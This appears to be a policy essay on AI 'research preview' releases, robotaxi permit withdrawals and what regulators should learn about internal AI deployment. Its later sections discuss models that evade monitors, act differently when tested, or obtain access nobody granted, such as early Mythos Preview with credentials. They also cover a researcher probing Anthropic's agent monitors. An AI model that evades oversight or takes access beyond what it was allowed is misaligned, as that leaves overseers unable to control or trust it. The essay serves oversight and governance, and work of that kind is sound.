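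Secrecy is a more practical difficulty, because outside evaluators would see unreleased models and training methods, and each additional person with access could leak them or become a target for spies. Some of the information is dangerous in itself. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their defenses against malicious employees in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description could help those employees. The same approach would work for most of what evaluators learn. Evaluators could publish whether the company had followed its approval process without revealing how it trains its models.

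Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic's June warnings about self-improving AI came days after it confidentially filed to go public, and skeptics read them as business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train." Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture.

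The waiting period is the part of the plan least open to this charge, because it would most hinder companies that already have a very strong model to build with. A small developer far from the frontier would not have to wait at all. The capability thresholds are more open to the charge. A newcomer that had nearly caught up might have to stop until its security matched that of companies with far more money, while those companies kept selling their existing models.

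*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Anthropic from the opposite direction, calling even the best practice the company hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal rules should leave states free to go further, and that complying with those rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both points would make the law less attractive to incumbents, whereas a company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would probably ask for the reverse.

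## Releasing AI models to outsiders under a research or preview label

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected outside organizations on April 7, 2026, six weeks after its own staff got it. Anthropic called this a "limited-release research preview". Other developers have used similar labels for models that anyone could use in a browser.

A developer can use a research or preview label in two different ways. It may admit a few users, study what happens and then decide whether to admit everyone else. Or it may admit everyone and use the label mainly to lower users' and regulators' expectations of the model. The table compares six releases that developers or reporters described as previews, experiments or tests.

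| Release | Who could use it | Who paid | Safety documents on the first day | When the label came off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone with an account | Nobody at first | A launch post that listed known faults | During 2023 |
| GPT-4 in Bing in India, before March 2023 | Some Bing users | Nobody | None public | It had no public label |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Subscribers and developers | All of them | System card | Never; OpenAI withdrew it from developers in July 2025 |
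| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Anyone | Nobody had to | None; a short model card came 22 days later | June 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organizations, later about 200 | The organizations, at a listed price | System card and risk report | Never; Mythos 5 succeeded it in June 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Vetted cyber defenders | Paying customers were next in line | Google's safety report is dated October | October 13, 2026 |

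### ChatGPT as a free research preview

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said that use would be free during the research preview and that it wanted feedback to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI called the release the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. Under this approach, a company uses what it learns from each model it releases to make the next one safer. ForkLog reports that OpenAI said its experience with two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex, had made ChatGPT safer.

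OpenAI probably meant this sincerely, but it set no limit on how many people could take part. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In February, OpenAI started selling a $20 monthly subscription while the free version was still labeled "Free Research Preview". By then people were using it for homework and office emails, and OpenAI was unlikely to shut it down even if it had nothing left to learn from the preview.

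### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, and said the model beat rivals on industry tests by "meaningful margins". Google published no model card, the document in which it usually describes a model's safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

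Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on April 3 that the model card was missing because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results at the production launch. Until then, it wanted to release the model in a limited way and improve it with users' feedback. That would have been a good explanation for a release to a few thousand people, but TIME reports that Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

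Google published the model card 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its account of the safety evaluations "meager", according to Fortune. A 17-page document published on April 28 reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, so the delay probably did no great harm. But if the results had been worse, the public would have been using the model for 34 days before anyone outside Google could read them. Google also gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, only after the release.

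That August, 60 UK legislators accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges it had signed in 2024. In a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they argued that calling a public model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers and state when they did their work. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside groups had tested the model.

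The legislators' definition is easy to apply, because an official only has to open the app and see whether it works. It would have covered ChatGPT from its first day. But it would not cover a model that a company shares with 50 partners or keeps for its own engineers, and those may be the stronger models. The date of the report matters less than the date of the tests. A company that publishes on launch day after a week of hurried testing has done less for safety than one that tests properly and publishes late. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if the report states when each test took place, so the part of the letter about test dates was at least as useful as the definition.

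Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback on brakes that don't work. The comparison is harsh, since a chatbot's mistake rarely injures anyone and robotaxi regulators do let companies test unfinished cars with the public on board. But those regulators can require a permit first and limit the number of cars, as NHTSA did with Zoox.

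Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. TIME reported that OpenAI published the one for Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after release, and that xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI issued no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. If Google has to publish a model card only at the production launch, it never has to publish one for a model that stays experimental. According to a footnote on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

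### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. But Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model launched, without the board's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized by Windows Central. The Indian outlet Madhyamam, drawing on an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

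OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the test by chance. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one. Much of this comes from insiders in a bitter dispute over Altman's leadership. Microsoft has confirmed that the test took place, but not who knew what at OpenAI.

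Microsoft went ahead without using an existing review process, as Uber did when it launched in San Francisco in 2016. The Bing release was harder to notice than Uber's cars because users in India had no way of telling which model had written an answer.

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in Bing to people from a waitlist as a preview. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently run into similar behavior months before. Microsoft told Semafor that it had tested a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, and that what it learned had informed the new preview. Early users had thus exposed the fault, as developers hope they will, but it was still present at launch.

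The preview's users also did not know which model they were testing. Fortune (2023) reports that Bing had been running GPT-4 for five weeks, but Microsoft revealed this only after OpenAI announced the model in March. Users could not have read OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 during those five weeks, because OpenAI published it with the announcement.

### Previews that customers pay for

California bans fares in robotaxi tests, but AI developers often sell their previews. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and, a week later, to those paying $20. It also charged developers who built the model into their own software. Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Customers paid $25 per million tokens they sent and $125 per million the model generated, according to the website hackermouse.

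A high price limits the number of users, so a paid preview can be safer than a free one. But the price also selects users by budget, and somebody who pays $200 a month probably wants to get work done and may not bother to report a strange answer. A developer that wants evidence would do better to choose users who are good at finding faults and charge them nothing, or even pay them.

Commercial use also makes a preview harder to end. In July 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers, who by then may have built products on it. By labeling the model a preview, OpenAI had usefully warned them from the start that it might not last. The warning would have been more useful with an end date, like the one NHTSA put on Zoox's demonstration.

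### Mythos Preview's outside partners

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because hackers could misuse its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They were to use the model to find flaws in important software before attackers could. Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In the card, Anthropic promised to use its findings when releasing later models.

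SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted another 150 organizations on June 2, including power, water and healthcare companies. A week later Anthropic released two more models. Mythos 5 went to organizations that already had the preview, with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, although Fortune (2026) reports that at least 95 percent of sessions never needed this.

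This is the best example in the table of limiting access before a wider release. After two months, Anthropic gave the public a more restricted version and kept the less restricted one for organizations it had vetted, rather than dropping the label and giving everyone the same version.

The partners were still doing real work with the model, so their use was deployment as well as testing. Anthropic's reasons for adding more partners had little to do with test results. In its announcement of the expansion, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to help those organizations early, but it doesn't show that the first 50 partners had used the model safely.

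Each new partner is another place where access could leak. If every organization had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker reach the model in a given month, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5 percent a month with 50 organizations and about 18 percent with 200. The real probabilities are unknown, but the calculation shows why an expansion from 50 to 200 deserves its own review even when every new partner is respectable.

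### Gemini 4 Argon's thirteen days

On September 30, 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Cyber defenders got access first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes Google's program for giving such groups an early start, which covers governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies.

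Google planned to widen access to Gemini 4 Argon once it was convinced that the model was robust enough, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that developers with paid accounts and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, but that Google gave no date for a general launch. On October 13, thirteen days after the first announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that the model was available to everyone.

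Google handled the release of Gemini 4 Argon much better than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept the public out at first, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing and on attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Thirteen days between limited and public access is enough time to find common faults and let defenders fix some urgent flaws, but it is very little time for partners to install a model, use it on serious work and report back, and for Google to act on what they found. Google could answer this doubt by publishing what it learned in those thirteen days and which finding led it to open access.

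OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. On September 3 it gave the model to a limited set of organizations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also published a system card that day. Because the gap was so short, OpenAI probably started with the smaller group to spread the launch over a few days, and that group's use should not count as a test.

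Governments can also control who joins a preview. In June, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". An outside official who can refuse a customer is a stronger check than a label, but if the arrangement is informal, the public has no criteria for judging the refusals.

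### Telling a limited test from a disclaimer

When a developer calls a release a "preview", an official can ask whom it has turned away. Anthropic could answer easily for Mythos Preview, and so could Google for Argon in early October. Google could have named few people it had kept from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The official can then ask what decision the developer will use the evidence to make, and what result would make it decide against a wider release. If access is already open to everyone, the developer has already decided to release the model widely.

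A developer can also switch from one use of the label to the other without announcing it, by opening access to the public and keeping the label. The simplest remedy is to allow no exemptions based on the label once the public can use the model. The developer could still call the model experimental, but would have to produce the same safety report as for any other release. California's law may need clarifying on this point, because it exempts access given mainly to evaluate a model, and a developer could describe an open preview as a very large evaluation.

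It is still worth using a label to remind people that a chatbot makes things up. But finished products do too, so people can learn little from the warning about whether the developer has completed its safety tests.

### Faults that only wide use finds

Developers argue, largely correctly, that the public will find problems no laboratory test would. Testers at a company tend to think alike and work office hours, while the public includes children, people in distress, speakers of hundreds of languages and people determined to break the system. Roose's conversation went wrong after it had run far longer than a typical search session. OpenAI still holds a version of this view. In 2026 it promised to widen access to its cyber defense models "as we learn", with stronger safeguards for more capable models.

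The argument supports wide use only up to a point. If a chatbot does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, by the same arithmetic as for robotaxi crashes.

| Who is using the chatbot | Conversations a day | Time to reach 300,000 | Dangerous conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 testers, 50 conversations each | 1,500 | 200 days | One every 67 days or so |
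| 10,000 volunteers, 3 each | 30,000 | 10 days | One every 3 days or so |
| 100 million people, 1 each | 100 million | Under 5 minutes | 1,000 |

Expanding a test from 30 people to 10,000 volunteers reveals the fault more than six months sooner. A further expansion to 100 million people saves another ten days but exposes a thousand people a day to the fault, probably before anyone at the company has read the first complaint. Finding a much rarer fault would take a larger group, and volunteers may behave better than the public. These are reasons to enlarge the group in steps, but they don't justify starting with everyone.

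The calculation also holds only if somebody notices the dangerous conversation. A user who gets bad medical advice may never learn it was bad, and one who gets help with a crime will not report it. Developers therefore cannot rely on complaints and have to search conversations for faults. Users should know this before they start.

### What a preview has to record and be able to undo

To learn from a preview, a developer needs a record of which version of the model each person used and when. Without it, engineers can't tell whether an update fixed a fault or caused it. The developer should also write down beforehand what it wants to find out, who will read the reports and who can act on them. In India, there was probably no one who could act on the reports, since users had encountered the fault and the launch went ahead anyway. A public summary of the faults found and the changes made would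 let outsiders judge whether the company had learned anything from the preview.

The developer must also be able to act quickly when it learns of a problem. Within days of Roose's article, Microsoft limited Bing's chatbot to five questions per conversation. This annoyed many users, but it stopped the long conversations in which the chatbot behaved worst, and Microsoft could relax the limit gradually as it fixed problems. Anthropic can also restrict Fable 5 without switching it off, because the product already passes some requests to an older model and Anthropic can send more kinds of request there.

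A model can also be withdrawn entirely, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, after the government approved. Customers can cope with a withdrawal more easily if the previous model is still running, so a developer should keep it available for as long as the new one is a preview.

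Some consequences cannot be undone. If a user has already broken into a hospital's network with a model's help, closing the account does not reverse the harm. A developer that lets people download a model's weights cannot recall them or repair every copy. It may still learn about faults from those users, but it can fix them only in the next model. It therefore has to test the model with users before releasing the weights, while the model runs only on the developer's own computers.

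## Detecting expansion and withdrawing permission

Microsoft and Anthropic could restrict their own models within days because they operated them. A regulator first has to find out that a test has grown beyond what the regulator reviewed, and then needs a power that fits the problem. In three well-known cases, officials withdrew permission from American robotaxi companies after a crash or a dangerous incident, not because a report had shown them that a test was growing.

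### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a cell phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate, spent 20 months on the case. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing with someone in the car, and Uber never filed anything with the state. The governor's 2015 order required only that a person inside or outside the car direct it if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies whose cars had nobody inside.

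Uber had meanwhile expanded its test in a way that an official would have wanted to know about. Until the fall of 2017, two employees rode in each car, one at the wheel and one in the passenger seat logging events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who logged events on a simpler tablet. It told investigators that this let it run more cars. With one person watching each car instead of two, a company with 100 trained employees could run 100 cars instead of 50.

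The NTSB accepted that the tablet made logging easier, but found that the change still gave the driver more to do and removed a safeguard. Uber's software relied heavily on the driver. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it waited a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

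Uber had evidence that its drivers weren't always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the rest. Cameras in the cars recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this driver's footage before the crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then, which could easily have reassured an official who asked only about experience.

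A permit requirement would not necessarily have prevented the Tempe crash. California required a permit but still allowed testing with only one person in the car. Pennsylvania did better after the crash. Its July 2018 guidance asks companies that test above 25 mph to put a second person in the front seat or give the driver extra training, and state officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced them. A state that asks companies at the start how they will supervise testing can later compare their practice with their answers.

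Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash. A week later Governor Doug Ducey suspended its tests in Arizona, where it had about half of its 200 self-driving cars, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*. Ducey had expected companies to make public safety their top priority, and in a letter quoted by Fortune (2018) he called the crash "an unquestionable failure to comply with this expectation". Arizona had set so few rules that he had little else to cite.

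The governor could act quickly because the permission came from an executive order. But the suspension applied only to Uber. When the NTSB finished its report, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and any other company could still test as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit.

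### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

California had permits, conditions and crash reports, and the DMV still took three weeks to suspend Cruise after its worst crash.

The DMV had already had a warning on August 17, 2023, when a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt. A week earlier, the CPUC had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at all hours. The day after the crash, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The cut exposed fewer people to risk while officials looked into the cause, but it did not change how the remaining cars drove.

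On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. By the DMV's account, the video they saw ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the robotaxi had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13.

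Cruise at first insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it. The firm's conclusion makes a deliberate cover-up less likely, but the DMV still did not know for ten days that the car had driven off with a person under it, the fact that mattered most for other pedestrians.

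On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it could have continued gathering evidence in California.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was very small compared with the billions of dollars that its owner, General Motors, had invested. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

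### Waymo on California's freeways, 2026

Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides that month. Its federal recall report, filed in June, described more than a dozen such incursions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July after updating its software, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

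On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11. The agency said the construction-zone incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (quoted in ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

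The DMV needed only six days because it already knew most of the facts. Waymo had paused once, reported the fault to the federal government and installed a fix, so when the fault recurred, officials did not have to work out whether it was a one-off. The April 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict where a company drives, whereas in 2023 it had to ask Cruise to agree to a smaller fleet.

Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. Its overall injury record is also strong, but an average over all its miles gives little information about the risk to road workers, who are a tiny share of the people its cars pass. A car that drives through a closure at freeway speed could kill several of them. The DMV was right to act on a repeated fault before it caused an injury.

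California's ban on Waymo's cars using state freeways will stay until the company "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will then decide whether they may return. This condition is better than a fixed suspension, which would end whether or not the cars had improved.

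### Taking back part of a permission

| Withdrawal | What prompted it | What the company lost | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | A death | All self-driving tests in Arizona | Test in other states, if they allowed it |
| Cruise, August 2023 | A collision with a fire truck and other incidents | Half its driverless fleet | Run the rest of the fleet as before |
| Cruise, October 2023 | The dragging of a pedestrian, and misleading information about it | Driverless testing and service | Test with a safety driver |
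| Waymo, November 2026 | Repeated drives into work zones | Driverless driving on freeways | Carry passengers on city streets, and test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel |

Arizona had given Uber a single permission to test, so the governor had little choice but to withdraw all of it. California could respond more precisely to Cruise and Waymo because it has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and it can now limit which roads each permit covers. A regulator can withdraw part of a permission only if it has already divided that permission into activities that a company can carry on separately.

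The division also makes officials more willing to act. Waymo carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and a DMV that could only shut down its whole California service might well have waited for an injury. A freeway ban makes some rides longer but leaves the service running. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather the evidence it needs to get the ban lifted. If the DMV had banned that testing too, Waymo would have had to make its case mostly from simulations and closed tracks.

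A partial withdrawal works only if the fault is confined to the part of the permission that the regulator withdraws. City streets also have construction zones and police roadblocks, so the software that failed on Route 101 may have similar trouble in San Francisco. The DMV can reasonably answer that cars move more slowly there and that Waymo has driven many more miles on such streets. It should still ask for reports of the city incidents when it reviews the freeway fix.

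The company and the public must also be able to tell whether a car is operating within its permission. Anyone can see a Waymo on a freeway, and video of the Highway Patrol incident circulated widely before the DMV announced its order. It is much harder to tell how an AI model is being used, because it can move from safety tests to work on its successor without any visible change.

### What officials can see inside an AI company

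NHTSA's 2025 letter to Zoox required the company to report each car's mileage monthly, report each crash within a business day, and provide video on request. Officials can use these records to calculate how fast a test is growing and check the company's account of what went wrong.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives officials a figure comparable to robotaxi mileage. Both laws require large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. SB 53 also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

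A summary of risk can stay the same while the activity it covers changes. Suppose Dunlin, the fictional AI developer, has ten researchers testing its new model in January and judges the risk to be low. In April the model writes most of its successor's training code, and Dunlin again judges the risk to be low. Both judgments might be correct, but an official who read only those conclusions would not learn that Dunlin had gone from testing the model to using it as the main way to build its next product.

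Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must provide more useful information. They must describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including its use in developing other models, but only when they place the model on the market.

### Two proposals for reporting internal use

Delaney and colleagues offer a template that would satisfy all three sets of rules. It covers the threat of a model misbehaving by itself and the threat of an employee or contractor misusing or stealing a model. For each threat, a developer would report on means, motive and opportunity.

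| | A model that misbehaves | An insider who misuses a model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Can it do the harm, and hide it from monitors? | How much more could the person do with this model than with public ones? |
| Motive | Does it break rules when it appears that nobody is watching? | How does the company vet staff, and how many has it flagged? |
| Opportunity | What can it change, and who checks? | How many people have each level of access? |

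Evidence that a model lacks the means to do harm weakens as models improve. Evidence that it lacks the opportunity depends on access controls and monitoring, which a company has to keep attacking to check that they still work. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with broad access will have both means and opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, since a model can behave well just because it recognizes that it is being tested.

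Opportunity is the most useful of the three factors for detecting expansion. Its section of the template covers what the model has worked on, whether it can run commands or edit code, whether it can increase its own access, and how much of its code is used without human review. If any of the three factors has become riskier since the last report, the developer would have to file an update within 14 days. Dunlin would therefore have to report soon after it let the model edit training code, even though the model was the same as in January. Quarterly reports would be a fallback for catching small changes that add up.

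But the template covers only systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, for example because they are more capable or have fewer safeguards. If Dunlin put the model on sale in May with the same safeguards, the version its engineers used might no longer be covered, even though it would still be writing the successor's code.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, avoid this problem by defining internal deployment by the work. They include any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, evaluating models or generating training data, whether or not customers can use it too. Their list of disclosures falls into four groups:

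- **Capabilities:** how the internal models differ from public ones, and what share of the company's internal computing they use
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they run without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews
- **Safeguards:** what monitoring is in place, and whether the company has tried to fool it
- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and what it will do if a model behaves badly

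Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They also want companies to report each new use on privileged tasks, even when a company thinks its existing safety case covers the risk. Reporting new uses would catch a change of purpose, the kind of growth that a risk assessment most easily misses. They acknowledge that frequent changes could mean frequent reports and tempt companies to rush them.

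### Four measures that would reveal expansion

Most of the information requested in these two proposals would help an official judge how dangerous a model is. Checking whether a test is still the one that was approved takes much less information, probably just four figures: the number of people using the model, the hours it works without human steering, the share of training-code changes that a person reviews, and any new access it has received. The table gives invented figures for Dunlin.

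| | January | February | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the model | 10 | 60 | 900 |
| Hours a week of real work without a person steering | 0 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Share of the model's training-code changes that a person reviewed | It made none | It made none | 40% |
| New access | Test machines | Ordinary product code | Training code and the computers that run it |

Anyone could see that the April activity differs from January's without understanding the model. Forty thousand hours a week is about 240 copies working around the clock. As with Tern, the invented robotaxi company, an official should compare each report with both the original approval and the previous quarter's report.

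The count of users shows how far the model has spread through the company. It needs to be broken down by level of access, as Delaney and colleagues suggest, because 900 people asking questions are less concerning than 20 who can let the model start training runs. The hours matter too, because the count can fall while the model's role grows if a few engineers each supervise hundreds of copies.

Hours a model works without human steering are the nearest equivalent to driverless miles. The count should include only real work, since researchers may leave a model running on test problems all weekend. Companies could distort the figure by having someone click "continue" once an hour. California's robotaxi reports have a similar weakness. The NTSB cites criticism that a company could reduce handovers to the driver by letting its software carry on in riskier situations. Officials should therefore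 check the logs when such a figure suddenly improves.

The share of changes reviewed can be accurate and still mislead. A person who reviews 40 changes in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the model starts producing ten times as many, the same person has 72 seconds for each, and the company can still report that a human reviewed every change. Similarly, Uber could have reported that a trained person supervised every mile its cars drove in Tempe. Asking for the numbers of changes and reviewers alongside the percentage would help.

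New access is the most informative of the four and the easiest to report promptly. The other figures rise gradually, but there is a specific moment when someone grants permission to edit training code. A company could notify the regulator whenever it gives a model access to training code, model weights or the systems that monitor it. If the model obtains access that nobody granted, as early versions of Mythos Preview did with credentials, the notice should describe that too.

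Charnock and colleagues prioritize a different set of four disclosures. Theirs also includes the share of changes reviewed, but the other three are the behaviors a company monitors and how it would respond, how far internal models have moved ahead of public ones, and the safeguards in place. They looked for disclosures with large benefits that would place little burden on companies. Their list would give a better picture of risk than user counts, hours and access, which are more useful for tracking growth.

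None of the four measures shows what the company gains. To measure that, Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing what the company spends on running models for AI research with what it pays its researchers. This comparison is the closest equivalent to a robotaxi fare, since it shows when the model's labor has become as valuable to the company as its employees' labor. It also reveals much about business strategy, so companies would resist it more than the other four.

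The figures should not take much work to collect. Google DeepMind already reports what share of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, and companies that keep logs of access and code changes could produce much of the rest automatically. They would first have to agree on definitions, because "steering" could mean approving every step or glancing at a daily summary.

### Checking what a company reports

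A developer could still report false or incomplete figures. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify a report without access to the models and surrounding systems, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, which creates a written record that regulators can later use against them.

Cruise's conduct is a reason to doubt this. The company had a legal duty to report crashes accurately and knew its car had recorded the event, but it sent NHTSA incomplete reports. Its written statements helped regulators punish it, but only after officials had obtained the footage. Kwon and Casper's point about regulators' lack of information applies here, since the DMV could not have asked for the missing part of the video until somebody told it the car had moved again.

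AI companies have begun to give outside testers access to their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR researcher, David Rein, also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This work shows that outside inspection is practical and that inspectors can find problems a company has missed. But the companies invited METR, and a company with something to hide could choose not to.

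A basic inspection of the four figures would take less than three weeks. Suppose a developer says that people review every change its model makes to training code, but they skip one in ten. An inspector who picks 30 changes at random and asks to see the review of each has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that wasn't reviewed. The inspector would have to choose the sample from the developer's complete log, because a developer choosing its own examples would pick ones that had been reviewed.

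Employees can see expansion that no report mentions. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But an engineer who notices that a model can now edit training code may have seen neither. Widening the model's access breaks no rule unless the company's own framework forbids it. If the company had told a regulator in writing what access the model would have, the engineer would know that something was wrong.

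According to the NTSB, none of the driver's colleagues at Uber had ever reported her before the Tempe crash. After the crash, Uber introduced a system that let any employee in its self-driving unit raise an issue and request that testing stop. An AI developer could do the same for internal use of a model. Employees would also need some assurance that management would act, because many of them would be asking to stop the use of a tool their colleagues rely on.

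### The confidentiality objection

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal use could show competitors how a company trains its models or alert them to a new model months before its release. A company that saw a rival devote much more computing power to automated research might feel it had to do the same. A thief or a misbehaving model could also use a precise description of a monitoring system to evade it.

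Their main reply is that different readers can get different reports. The public would receive a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the details through the secure channels that auditors already use. Companies could also publish some facts after a delay. Charnock and colleagues say a company can usually disclose with little danger how it trains a model to behave well, but that disclosing the monitors meant to catch bad behavior is riskier.

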